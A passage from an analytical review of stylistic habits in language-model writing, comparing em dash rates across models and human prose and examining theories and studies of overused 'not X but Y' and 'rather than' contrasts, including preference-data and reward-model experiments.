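| GPT-4o Mini | 4.16 | 4.23 | 6.03 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
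| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Without the extra instruction, eight of the twelve models used more dashes than the human mean of 3.23. GPT-4.1 used 3.3 times the human mean, which was still slightly fewer than Charlotte Brontë used. All twelve models used far fewer than the most dash-heavy human essays.

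Keleher did a smaller count in *Your dashes suggest which model you’re copy-pasting from*, collecting 15 answers from each of 17 models asked to write blog, Reddit and LinkedIn posts. Keleher's *Em dash investigation code* divides the number of dashes by the number of characters. At about six characters per word, his results come to 11 dashes per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1 and 3.4 for GPT-4o, both close to Freeburg's figures.

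In *Dash It All! Is AI Em Dash Addiction Real?*, Chambers gave five short prompts to each of 27 models on Amazon's Bedrock service. Eight Llama models produced no em dashes. Palmyra X4, from the company Writer, also produced none, but its successor, Palmyra X5, had the highest rate, at about 22 per 1,000 words. Each model wrote only about 500 words, so that rate is based on roughly 11 dashes.

A model that uses no em dashes in these counts may still use other dashes or double hyphens. In Keleher's test, Llama 4 Maverick used no em dashes but 13 spaced en dashes, and Chambers found the same preference in Claude Opus 4.1. Freeburg checked the two Llama models in the table for en dashes and double hyphens and found neither. In *Opus 5 doesn't use em-dashes in code comments*, a programmer reports a session in which Claude Fable wrote 11 em dashes in code comments, and after a switch to Claude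 Opus 5 the comments contained 36 double hyphens. Opus 5 still used em dashes in its chat replies.

Goedecke writes that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, didn't overuse em dashes, but that GPT-4o used about ten times as many and GPT-4.1 used even more. He doesn't say how he measured this, but the timing fits *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (Czuma, 2026), which found that dashes in medical preprints became more common only after 2023. A good explanation therefore has to account for GPT-3.5 and the Llama models as well as GPT-4.1.

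### Explanations from the training text

The simplest explanation is that models use em dashes because people do. McGill OSS's *Why Did LLMs Steal Our Em-Dashes?* reports about 1.6 em dashes per 1,000 words in OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that resembles the training data of early models. GPT-4.1's rate is more than six times as high. Genre explains some of that gap, since published essays contain more em dashes than the average web page, but GPT-4.1 still used over three times as many as the human essayists. Ordinary training text alone also doesn't explain why GPT-3.5 used so few.

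People may use few em dashes because they are awkward to type. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) points out that standard keyboards have no em dash key, so people need a shortcut, a menu or an autocorrect rule, while a model can produce the character as easily as a comma. This may help explain why an email full of em dashes seems odd to readers. But a model trained on what people typed would also learn their low rate, whatever its cause.

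Goedecke's preferred explanation is that models learned the em dash from old books. He argues that once the value of language models became clear, developers wanted more high-quality text and began to scan printed books. Court filings show that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, started doing so in February 2024. Goedecke assumes that OpenAI did something similar, and that the scanned books were older on average than the pirated ones in earlier training data. He estimates that books from the late 1800s and early 1900s contain about 30% more dashes than modern prose.

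That difference is too small to explain GPT-4.1's dash rate. Dash use in English prose peaked in 1860 at an average of 3.5 per 1,000 words, while GPT-4.1 produced 10.62. Even a model that matched the 1860 average would use only about a third as many dashes as GPT-4.1.

Any realistic mixture would have even less effect. Suppose that a fifth of the text a model learned from dated from 1860 and the rest had a modern rate of 2.6. The average would be

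$$0.2 \times 3.5 + 0.8 \times 2.6 = 2.78$$

dashes per 1,000 words, an increase of 7% over modern prose. For that fifth to raise the average to 10.62, the old books would need about 43 dashes per 1,000 words, nearly four times the rate in *Jane Eyre*.

The dates also fit the old-books explanation poorly. Goedecke places the change in OpenAI's models between November 2022 and July 2024. If OpenAI had started scanning when Anthropic did, it would have had about five months to buy the books, scan them and train a model on them. Goedecke concedes that he may be wrong about when OpenAI started and how old the books were. He also wonders why a model that learned its punctuation from nineteenth-century writers doesn't otherwise write like them. Old books may have slightly raised the rate of em dashes before tuning, but something else must have caused most of the increase.

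Another theory is that models learned the habit from articles on Medium, a blogging platform that automatically turns two hyphens into an em dash. Goedecke cites a comment on the programmers' forum Hacker News that attributes this view to Medium's chief executive. He objects that a writer who types two hyphens has already decided to interrupt the sentence, so the conversion changes the character but not the number of interruptions.

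The convention is much older than Medium. As Oikofuge explains, typewriters had no dash key either, so authors typed two or three hyphens and subeditors marked them for the typesetter to replace. Automatic conversion could help explain why models write "—" rather than "--", and a count of em dash characters would rise if training text shifted from "--" to "—". But conversion can't explain why GPT-4.1 interrupts its sentences so much more often than people do.

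### Explanations from how models generate text

According to *A fine line* (Lumley, 2025), Maria Sukhareva adds a second cause to the old-books theory. She thinks an em dash takes fewer tokens than other ways of setting off a parenthetical remark. *The Optionality Trap* (Lamba) describes her evidence, which is that removing the dash often makes the sentence longer.

Goedecke finds this unconvincing. He checked OpenAI's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and found that the dash itself has no particular advantage. A comma is just as short and could replace many of the dashes. He also points out that the paraphrasing experiment did not include sentences without dashes as a control. Paraphrases of those may also be longer than the originals.

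It is also unclear what would make a model use fewer tokens. Pretraining does not reward a model for shortening existing text, and model judges' bias towards length pushes preference tuning towards longer responses. A developer could penalise length, but Goedecke notes that GPT-4o had much easier ways to save tokens than changing its punctuation.

Lamba's own theory is that models overuse the dash because it keeps their options open, a property he calls optionality. A model can't go back to revise, so it has to choose a punctuation mark before it has produced the words that follow. A colon commits it to an explanation or a list, and a semicolon to a parallel thought, but almost anything can follow a dash. Lamba argues that when many continuations are plausible, the dash is the mark least likely to turn out wrong.

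If the theory is right, models should overuse the dash most, compared with human writers, where the next words are most uncertain. A researcher could test this by using the model's own probabilities to measure that uncertainty, but Lamba has not done so. Goedecke objects that other punctuation marks are equally flexible, which is true of the comma at least.

The Llama models are harder for both theories to explain. They also write one token at a time and use the same English punctuation, yet Freeburg found no em dashes in about 40,000 words from two of them. The fact that em dashes are optional might still influence where a model places them once tuning has made them common.

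Lamba also suggests that one dash makes the next more likely, because the model follows the style of its own earlier text. Keleher noticed something similar in spacing. Claude Opus 4.7 put spaces around its dashes in some answers and not in others, but it generally kept to whichever style it had used first. Whether one dash makes another more likely would need a separate test, since Keleher's observation only shows consistency in how the dashes are formatted.

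### The dialect and taste of raters

Since raters may have contributed to the overuse of "delve", Goedecke asked whether their dialect could also explain the overuse of em dashes. He searched a dataset of Nigerian English and found 0.22 em dashes per 1,000 words. That is less than a tenth of the modern rate in the corpus study and well under half the rate that Pew Research Center found on web pages. One dataset can't represent every rater's English, and people may like punctuation that they rarely type. Even so, the available figures give no reason to think that dialect led raters to favour dashes.

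Raters may have liked dashes for other reasons. Goedecke suggests that dashes make an answer sound conversational, and Freeburg mentions their association with educated, literary prose. The most direct evidence comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. When the podcaster Theo Von asked why ChatGPT used so many, Altman said that "a lot of users like em dashes, so we added more em dashes", and that there were now probably too many. 99% Invisible, which broadcast the exchange, doubts that this fully explains why ChatGPT uses them so much.

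Altman's answer makes tuning a likely cause of the em dashes in OpenAI's models, but he didn't explain how tuning added them. OpenAI could have added dashes through the example answers, the preference data or the reward model. He also spoke of users, who aren't necessarily the people OpenAI pays to rate answers.

The theory of preference tuning gives an idea of how strong the taste would have to be. Suppose the number of dashes in a 1,000-word answer varies at random around an average $\lambda$, following a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of scattered events. If each dash adds $b$ to the answer's reward, tuning to the optimum changes the average to

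$$\lambda' = \lambda\, e^{b/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is again the drift penalty. To get from the human mean of 3.23 to GPT-4.1's 10.62, the exponential factor has to be 3.29. With $\beta = 0.1$ this requires a bonus of about 0.12 per dash. A rater with that preference would choose an answer with one extra dash over an otherwise identical one 53% of the time.

But the bonus adds up over an essay. The same rater would choose an essay with GPT-4.1's average number of dashes over one with the human average 71% of the time, which is a fairly strong preference. The calculation assumes that the model used dashes at the human rate before preference tuning, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it did. If the example answers already contained many dashes, a weaker preference would be enough to explain GPT-4.1's average. Juzek and Ward tested whether readers prefer answers with overused words, but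 neither Goedecke nor Freeburg ran a similar test for dashes.

The habit of using em dashes can also spread from one developer's models to another's. Goedecke is certain that current models have picked up some of the habit by training on other models' output, though he doubts this is the main reason Chinese models use the dash.

### Freeburg's markdown theory

Freeburg traces language models' frequent use of em dashes to markdown. Much of the well-organised text on the web comes from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow, where people write in markdown. In markdown, a hyphen introduces a list item and a row of hyphens separates sections. Freeburg proposes that models learn from this to treat dashes in general as boundaries between units of meaning. A model that has to write prose can't use headings and bullet points, but it can still use the em dash, which is also ordinary punctuation.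 Tuning then strengthens or weakens the habit.

The em dash is not a markdown symbol, as Freeburg acknowledges, so the theory requires models to carry over a habit from hyphens to a different character with a different use. To look for evidence of this, Freeburg recommends that future research count how often the various dashes appear at structural boundaries in a training corpus.

In the first study, telling models to avoid markdown eliminated it from the output of every model except Claude Haiku 3.5, which still used a little. GPT-4.1 kept 86% of its em dashes and DeepSeek V3 kept 78%. Freeburg takes this as support for the theory, which predicts that em dashes will survive such an instruction. But nobody had told the models to avoid em dashes, so the same result would follow if the dashes had nothing to do with markdown.

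The Claude results are harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 98% of its dashes under an instruction that didn't mention them. This suggests that dashes and formatting are connected in Claude, as Freeburg believes, but it contradicts the prediction that the dashes would remain. Freeburg attributes the difference between companies to tuning and admits that this makes the theory difficult to refute, because tuning that amplifies or suppresses the markdown habit could explain any number of dashes.

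The table provides another rough check. If both habits have the same source, models that use more markdown should also use more dashes. They generally do, with a correlation of about 0.57 across the twelve models. But Claude Opus 4.6 combined many dashes with little markdown, and the sample includes several models from the same company, which probably share much of their training.

For the second study, Freeburg gave four of the models a third version of the task, which also told them not to use em dashes. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words.

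| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Avoid markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Avoid markdown and em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

GPT-4.1 still used more dashes than the average human essayist after being told to use none. In a supplementary test with 5,000-word essays on three topics, its rate fell from 14.03 without instructions to 6.97 with the ban.

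Freeburg concludes that a structural impulse overrides the instruction to avoid em dashes. But models often fail to follow negative instructions, and the study didn't test a comparable ban on another mark, such as the semicolon. Freeburg argues that semicolons don't resist suppression in this way, and uses this against the idea that raters simply reward prestigious punctuation. However, the experiments counted only em dashes and markdown, so they provide no data to support the claim about semicolons.

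The third study matters most for the theory because it measures em dash use before tuning. Freeburg ran the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on the same ten topics. The base model produced 28 markdown features and four em dashes (0.49 per 1,000 words) in 8,186 words. The tuned model produced five markdown features and no em dashes in 9,241 words. Freeburg takes the four dashes as confirming that pretraining leaves a latent tendency, which tuning can amplify.

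Four dashes are too few to support that. With so small a count, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.13 and 1.25 per 1,000 words. Even the upper figure is well below the mean of the human essays, and the observed rate of 0.49 is close to that of ordinary web pages. The base model therefore shows no special tendency to use dashes. Any model trained on human text would produce a few, with or without markdown.

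The contrast with the tuned model is uncertain too. If both versions used dashes at the same rate, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of all four dashes appearing in the base model's text. The larger samples clearly show that tuned Llama models avoid the em dash, but this means that experiments on Llama cannot show tuning amplifying its use. Freeburg recognises this limitation and notes that a better test would need the unreleased base version of a model such as GPT-4.1.

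### How developers reduced the dashes

For a long time, users complained that ChatGPT kept using em dashes even when they told it to stop. In November 2025 Sam Altman announced that it would now avoid them if users asked in their custom instructions, a setting that applies to all of a user's chats. He called this a "small but happy win". According to Gizmodo, the change followed the release of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI promoted as better at following instructions, and did not appear to alter the model's default style. Some users replied to Altman that they still saw dashes.

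The default rate of em dash use changed too. In Freeburg's first study, GPT-5.4 used 1.43 dashes per 1,000 words, 87% fewer than GPT-4.1 and less than half the human mean. The decline was uneven over time, or at least across tasks. In posts Keleher had designed to attract dashes, GPT-5.5 used about 4 per 1,000 words.

The largest recent comparison is *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), from the marketing agency Graphite. It covers 10,000 human articles and 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. Matching the topics removes most of the context shift. GPT-6 Astra used 88% fewer em dashes than the human writers had before ChatGPT. Gemini 3.1 Pro also used far fewer than people, and Claude Opus 5 used about as many.

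Em dashes then almost disappeared from the output of Anthropic's next models. *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026) reports Graphite's figures of 2.92 em dashes per 1,000 words for Claude Opus 5 and 0.015 for Opus 5.5, or about one in 67,000 words.

Arena, a site where users compare models' answers, found a similar fall but much higher rates. *AI写作特征减少* (2026), from the Chinese news site IT之家, reports that Opus 5 used 15.2 dashes per 1,000 words in Arena's chat answers and Opus 5.5 used 0.8. Opus 5 used dashes about five times as often in those answers as in Graphite's articles, where its rate was close to the human one.

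Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, shows the same change. *Claude戒掉了99%的破折号，人类却开始染上“AI 味* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis put 900 questions to it and to its predecessor. The older model averaged 6.4 em dashes per answer, while Fable 5.2 used about one in every 20 answers. Fable 5.2's answers were also 43% shorter, but its em dashes per word still fell by close to 99%. Artificial Analysis nevertheless estimated that its prose would be judged more natural than the older model's only 25% of the time.

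These figures also count against the theory that models use dashes to save tokens. If that were the main reason, dash frequency should have some consistent relation to answer length. But Fable 5.2 stopped using the dash while its answers became much shorter, and Opus 5.5 stopped while its answers in Arena's sample grew from 453 words to 481.

Anthropic has not said which change in training removed the dashes. Druck suspects that developers now test for well-known signs of AI writing and train against them, but he told Franzen that this was a guess. Successive models from the same company can differ a hundredfold in how often they use the dash, far more than any two periods of English prose since 1750.

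## "It's not X, it's Y" and related contrasts

While em dashes were disappearing from Claude's prose, contrasts such as "it's not X, it's Y" and "not X but Y" stayed. These constructions reject one alternative and assert another. One of them, "rather than simply", occurred 32 times as often in Druck's test of Claude Opus 5.5 as in human articles on the same topics. The milder "not just X but Y" keeps X and adds something bigger. Oremus (2026), in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, an article for The Atlantic, reports that the most popular name for the habit is "negative parallelism", while a product manager at OpenAI calls it "contrastive phrasing". A more descriptive name is corrective contrast, since the construction normally corrects something.

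### When a contrast is needed

Suppose a user reports that a program is still slow after a CPU upgrade. "The bottleneck is not the CPU but the disk" is a good answer, because it rules out the explanation the user had acted on. If the user had only asked why the program is slow, without mentioning the CPU, the same answer would bring up the CPU only to dismiss it, and "the bottleneck is the disk" would be enough.

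The example comes from Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, a study of the Mandarin construction *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). They derive two conditions for using it from the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation, in which a contribution should be relevant and give as much information as the exchange requires but no more. First, the context has to make the rejected alternative something the reader might consider, though nobody needs to have stated it and a common misconception is enough. Second, rejecting it has to tell the reader something new, so a contrast is redundant if the answer already ruled out the CPU two paragraphs earlier.

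A contrast can therefore be correct but unnecessary. The sentence about the disk is true in all these conversations.

### An old figure of speech

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) connects the chatbot habit with epanorthosis, a figure from classical rhetoric in which speakers return to something they have just said to strengthen, soften or retract it. Cicero did this in his first speech against Catiline: "Yet this man lives. Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Quintilian, writing around 95 CE, noted that pretending to reconsider one's words makes a speech seem unprepared and the speaker less calculating.

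The match is loose because Cicero was correcting his own statement that Catiline was alive, whereas readers complain that chatbots correct statements nobody has made. Antithesis, which sets two opposed ideas side by side, is a closer precedent because it needs no earlier statement. Oremus quotes Shakespeare's *Julius Caesar* ("The fault, dear Brutus, is not in our stars, but in ourselves"), the football coach Vince Lombardi ("winning isn't everything; it's the only thing") and a 1990s advertisement for frozen pizza ("It's not delivery. It's DiGiorno").

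### How much more often models use contrasts

Pangram, which sells AI-detection software, told Oremus that "not just X but Y" sentences are about three times as common in AI writing as in human writing. Druck's industry study gives higher estimates for a group of expressions that includes "rather than", "not just" and "not simply". It found that GPT-6 Astra used them 12 times as often as human writers did before ChatGPT. According to a later academic summary, the group also includes "does not", which often doesn't express a contrast.

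The ratio for the whole group is a better guide than the ratios for single phrases, some of which are far higher. Claude Opus 5 used "less X, more Y" comparisons 82 times as often as people, and Opus 5.5 used the pattern "is more than a … it" 98 times as often. Druck searched for every phrase that models overuse and found thousands, and the most extreme ratios in a list that long usually belong to phrases that people hardly ever write.

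Genre affects the frequency of these contrasts as much as it does that of bullets or dashes. Boggia counted "not X, but Y" and its close variants in human texts of seven genres and in texts that three Claude models wrote for the same genres. The human rate ranged from 1.2 per 10,000 words in Wikipedia articles to 17.2 in John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*. In speeches, the models used the construction 2.2 times as often as the human speakers, who included Lincoln and Jefferson. In informal question-and-answer writing, they used it only about a sixth as often as the human writers did.

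Boggia notes that neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres at once. The software that finds the contrasts may also distort the comparison. In an Italian version that Boggia checked by hand, 82% of the hits in model text were real corrections, but only 17% of those in human text were. If the English version makes errors at the same rates, models use the contrast in speeches about 11 times as often as humans do, rather than 2.2 times, and most of their shortfall in informal answers disappears.

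### Needed and needless uses in Mandarin

Peng and colleagues measured both how often models use the contrast and how often the context warrants it. They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to five commercial models and collected 5,285 usable answers. For comparison, they used human-written community answers, exam responses, student essays and other texts.

| Source | Contrasts per 10,000 Chinese characters | Ratio to human reference |
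|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 8.68 | 9.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 6.75 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.59 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.41 | 3.6 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 2.38 | 2.5 |
| Human reference | 0.94 | 1 |

The human rate is based on 38 occurrences, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be anywhere between about 0.67 and 1.3. Even 1.3 is well below every model's rate. The search also accepted forms without a comma in human text but not in model text, so the model-to-human ratios are, if anything, too low. A bigger concern is that the people and the models were answering different questions. A user who asks a chatbot for advice may have more misconceptions to correct than an examiner does.

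Peng and colleagues classify each contrast's function as defective, optional, or substantive. A contrast is defective if it rejects something true, attributes a view to someone who doesn't hold it, or disrupts the reader's understanding. Otherwise, it is substantive if the two alternatives really contrast, the context gives a reason to consider the rejected one, and the correction adds something. If it fails any of these three tests, it is optional, meaning correct but unneeded.

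| Function | 307 model uses | 33 human uses |
|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 45.9% | 63.6% |
| Optional | 52.8% | 33.3% |
| – nothing in the context raised the alternative | 24.1% | 12.1% |
| – the correction added nothing new | 28.0% | 21.2% |
| – the alternatives did not really contrast | 0.7% | 0% |
| Defective | 1.3% | 3.0% |

The models almost never got a contrast wrong, but more than half of their contrasts were redundant. The redundant ones had a median position 86% of the way through the answer, compared with 34% for substantive ones, and often followed a phrase that announces a summary. A model that ends an answer by restating its main point may repeat a correction it has already made.

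The comparison with people is weaker. With only 33 human uses, the gap between 52.8% and 33.3% is borderline significant. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled the model uses and the researchers reviewed its labels, while a different AI system labelled the human uses without any review. The categories are also hard to apply. Two people with a background in linguistics independently classified 100 cases as substantive, optional or defective, and agreed on 77.

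The five models averaged 5.2 contrasts per 10,000 characters. If the annotated uses are typical, the two tables together imply that optional contrasts were about nine times as common in the models' text as in the human reference, and substantive ones about four times as common, a result Peng and colleagues do not state. Poor judgment about when to use the form can't explain all of the excess. Some of the additional substantive uses may come from the difference in prompts, and some from answers that introduce a mistaken view and then correct it.

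### "Rather than" in research papers

The second large study covers English and a less noticeable form of the contrast, "rather than". In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) counted the phrase in papers on natural language processing (NLP), the field that includes research on language models. Its frequency rose about sevenfold, from 0.134 times per 1,000 words in 4,744 papers from 2019 to 0.993 in 1,821 papers from 2026. The share of papers containing it rose from 36% to 94%.

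Writers switching from similar connectives can explain only a small part of the rise in "rather than", which gained 0.859 occurrences per 1,000 words while "instead of" and "as opposed to" together lost 0.078. The form "X, not Y" also rose, from 0.049 to 0.201 per 1,000 words. These figures understate the change because most of the 2019 matches were false hits.

Zamaraeva and colleagues tested whether models produce "rather than" themselves by having them write whole papers from only the titles and abstracts of real ones. The table shows how often the phrase appears per 1,000 words in the models' first drafts. The GPT models worked from 200 papers from each year, and the Claude and Tülu models from about 45. The rates in the original papers were much the same in these smaller sets as in the larger ones (0.07 and 1.11).

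| Writer | From 2019 titles and abstracts | From 2026 titles and abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 0.04 | 0.21 |

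The 2019 column is the cleaner comparison because those authors had no chatbot to help them and the models wrote about the same topics in the same genre. GPT-6 Sol used the phrase 18 times as often as the authors did, and context shift can't account for much of that difference.

GPT-4o, however, used these contrasts at close to the human rate. According to Goedecke, it was also the model with which OpenAI's em dash use surged, so the two habits must have appeared at different times. GPT-4o's near-human rate of contrasts also rules out any explanation that applies equally to all chatbots.

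The models then revised their papers in response to a critical review by GPT-4o. In the papers based on 2019 abstracts, GPT-6 Sol's rate of "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84, but its rate of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. A developer who penalised only "rather than" might likewise reduce its use but increase the use of "X, not Y".

### Which contrasts annoy readers

Peng and colleagues judged contrasts by linguistic criteria, without asking readers for their reactions. Zamaraeva and colleagues used readers' reactions, but only two readers labelled the main sample, and both had co-written the study. They read 1,000 uses of "rather than", each with the sentence before and after it, and marked the ones that annoyed them for any reason. They did not know which year a sentence came from, but they had expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more.

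One annotator found 11.5% of the 2026 uses annoying, compared with 1.6% of the 2019 uses. The other found 8.3% of the 2026 uses annoying and none of the 2019 uses. The first marked 91 uses as annoying and the second 66, but they agreed on only 19. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.18, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each was fairly consistent when rating the same item again, so most of the disagreement reflects a difference in taste.

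A low rate per use can still spoil many papers. If each use annoys a reader with probability $p$, independently of the others, a paper with $k$ uses contains at least one annoying use with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

The median 2026 paper has six uses. If each has an 11.5% chance of being annoying, the chance that at least one is annoying is 52%. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that the average chance across all the 2026 papers is 51% for the first annotator and 42% for the second. The second figure is probably too high, because the calculation assumes that uses are independent, and the ones that annotator found annoying clustered in certain papers.

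The annoying uses tended to present the chosen alternative much more favourably than the rejected one. Without seeing the labels, GPT-6 Sol rated how favourably the author presented each alternative, from −2 to +2. In uses that annoyed the first annotator, the chosen alternative scored 2.2 points above the rejected one, compared with 0.9 in legitimate uses. The second annotator's labels showed a smaller gap in the same direction. "Meaningful signals rather than artifacts" favours one alternative in this way, since no researcher sets out to study artifacts.

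Another irritating type is the disavowal, in which authors say they are not making a stronger claim, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In a separate comparison set, 28% of GPT-5.6 Sol's uses were disavowals, compared with none of GPT-4o's 46 uses or the 40 from 2019 papers. Disavowals in that set annoyed the first annotator 52% of the time and the second 21%, while other uses annoyed them 9% and 5% of the time.

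### Do raters reward contrasts?

Both research teams suspected preference tuning and checked whether the data used for it favoured answers with these contrasts. Zamaraeva and colleagues analysed four public preference datasets and estimated how much a contrast changed an answer's odds of being chosen, after adjusting for length. An odds ratio above 1 means that answers with the contrast were chosen more often.

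| Dataset | Rater | "rather than" | "not only … but" | "X, not Y" | "not X but Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 0.94 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| HelpSteer2 | people | 1.37 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| HelpSteer3 | people | 1.24 | 1.13 | 1.35 | 1.25 |

Human raters favoured "rather than" more clearly than the model judges did. Ratios of this size would be enough to produce a strong habit. If the phrase itself caused the advantage in HelpSteer3, tuning to the optimum with a drift penalty of $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply the odds of an answer containing it by $1.24^{10}$, or about 8.6. But answers with "rather than" may also be more careful or better argued, and the analysis can't separate the effect of the phrase from that of the answer's quality.

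For Mandarin, the evidence from preference data is much weaker than the headline percentages suggest. Peng and colleagues report that preferred answers contained the construction 14.7% more often than rejected ones in the Tülu 3 data and 26.5% more often in the Olmo 2 data. The counts were 86 answers against 75 and 253 against 200, in datasets that each have hundreds of thousands of pairs, most of which contain little Chinese. After they adjusted for length and the proportion of Chinese text, the odds ratios were 0.95 and 1.04, neither significantly different from 1. The two datasets also share most of their prompts, so they provide little independent confirmation of each other.

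Tests on edited text come closer to isolating the effect of the contrast. Zamaraeva and colleagues took 424 sentences containing "rather than" and had four reward models from the Skywork family score each one with and without that clause. The full sentence scored higher in 76% to 89% of cases. Much of this difference came from length, since adding a clause of the same length without a contrast produced most of the same gain. The original still scored higher than this replacement in 67% to 71% of cases. This doesn't prove that the models reward contrasts as such, because the replacement also changed the sentence's meaning.

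Peng and colleagues ran a similar experiment with five reward models from different developers. They compared the original answers with versions that put the rejected alternative second ("Y, not X") and versions that omitted it. For contrasts they had classed as optional, three of the five models preferred the original order in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth weakly preferred the original order, and the fifth preferred the reordered version. In a smaller set of pairs with equal scores for general quality, three models preferred the original to the version without the rejected alternative about 69% of the time, and the other two split almost evenly.

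They also asked two language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to choose between the versions. On a scale where 0.5 is a tie and 1 is a strong preference for the original, which kept the contrast, Claude averaged 0.630 when nothing in the context called for the contrast and 0.632 when something did. GPT-6.1 Sol's preference was much weaker (0.519 for uncalled-for contrasts), and context made just as little difference to it.

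Two answers about sport illustrate this. In one, a swimmer who has struggled with injuries wins a race and says they are thinking not of the touch of the wall but of all the mornings of training. The contrast makes sense because a new champion would naturally think of the finish. The other answer says Messi's World Cup title came not from finally winning but from twenty-odd years of effort. Nobody had denied the effort, and a team does get the title by winning the final. The judge called the Messi sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it to the edited version because it read smoothly and passionately.

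Developers who use such judges in training would reward contrasts even where they weren't needed. This doesn't show that any developer's judges caused the habit. Most of the experiments also used models' own sentences as the originals, and these may read more naturally than the edited versions.

### Instructions to be honest

UltraFeedback's creators generated 256,000 answers with various models, and for each answer they told the model to follow a randomly chosen principle, such as helpfulness or honesty. Because the assignment was random, Zamaraeva and colleagues could measure the effect of the instruction itself.

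Answers written under the honesty principle had 1.15 times the odds of containing "rather than" as those written under helpfulness, and 1.34 times the odds of containing "not X but Y". For "not only … but", which inflates a claim, the odds ratio was 0.68. The models apparently corrected more and exaggerated less when asked to be honest. An instruction to state a level of confidence did not make any of the three forms more common.

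Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that something similar happens in training. Developers want models to seem honest and well calibrated, and an easy way to seem so is to mention a stronger claim and decline to make it. A rater may read one such sentence as a sign of care and, as with "delve", never sees how often the pattern recurs.

The conjecture fits the disavowals well, but the effect on "rather than" is small. The answers also came from 2023 models, and an instruction in a prompt may not have the same effect as a training objective.

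### Why open models use so few contrasts

Researchers can test whether tuning creates the habit by comparing open models at different stages of training. Peng and colleagues gave their Chinese prompts to 12 checkpoints from five open model families, all of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. The construction was more frequent after SFT than in the base model in all five families, and more frequent still after DPO in Tülu 3 and Olmo 2, the only two with a DPO checkpoint.

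The increases were tiny. The largest was 0.165 occurrences per 10,000 characters of any kind, while the commercial models' rates on the same measure ranged from 1.10 to 3.13. Ten of the 12 checkpoints stayed below about half the human density. The direction of the change is also uncertain. When Peng and colleagues left out answers cut off at the length limit, Olmo 2's rate fell from base to SFT instead of rising. In another family, MiMo, much of the construction's frequency came from repetition.

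Tülu 3 shows no lasting rise in contrasts in English. Of the 45 papers it wrote from 2019 abstracts, three contained "rather than" after SFT, six after DPO and three in the final version. The tuned models that researchers can study rarely overuse contrasts, even though the reward models and raters they can study tend to favour them. The heavy use is in recent commercial models, whose training data is not public.

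The Tülu result is limited evidence against the preference theory. GPT-4o judged the answers in Tülu 3's preference data, where "rather than" had an odds ratio of only 1.09. Even the idealised formula with $\beta = 0.1$ therefore predicts little more than a doubling, which the experiment could easily miss with so few occurrences. A dataset reflecting the stronger preferences of HelpSteer's human raters might have a different effect. Tülu 3 is also smaller and older than the commercial models that overuse contrasts, and GPT-4o, a commercial model of about the same age, doesn't overuse "rather than" either.

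Other explanations have trouble with the same facts:

- Boggia suggests that models learned the form from advertising copy and motivational posts, and that raters then rewarded it. The first part is unmeasured, and if such text were enough on its own, base models should already overuse contrasts. In Mandarin they don't.
- Several experts told Oremus that the form lets a model hedge. After "this is", the words "not just" are a safe continuation, then comes the obvious description, and the model can put off the more interesting one. But "Y rather than X" and "Y, not X" assert the chosen alternative first, so they postpone nothing, and these are the forms that increased most in NLP papers.
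- Elyas Masrour, an engineer at Pangram, told Oremus that models keep the habit because they train on one another's text. This could explain how it spread and why it lasts, though some model must have had it first. It also fits Tülu 3, whose developers gathered their data when models like GPT-4o still used "rather than" at a human rate.

OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT overuses the construction and told Oremus that it is working to broaden the chatbot's repertoire. It has not explained the cause, and Oremus doubts that the companies know it.

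### What a controlled retraining would show

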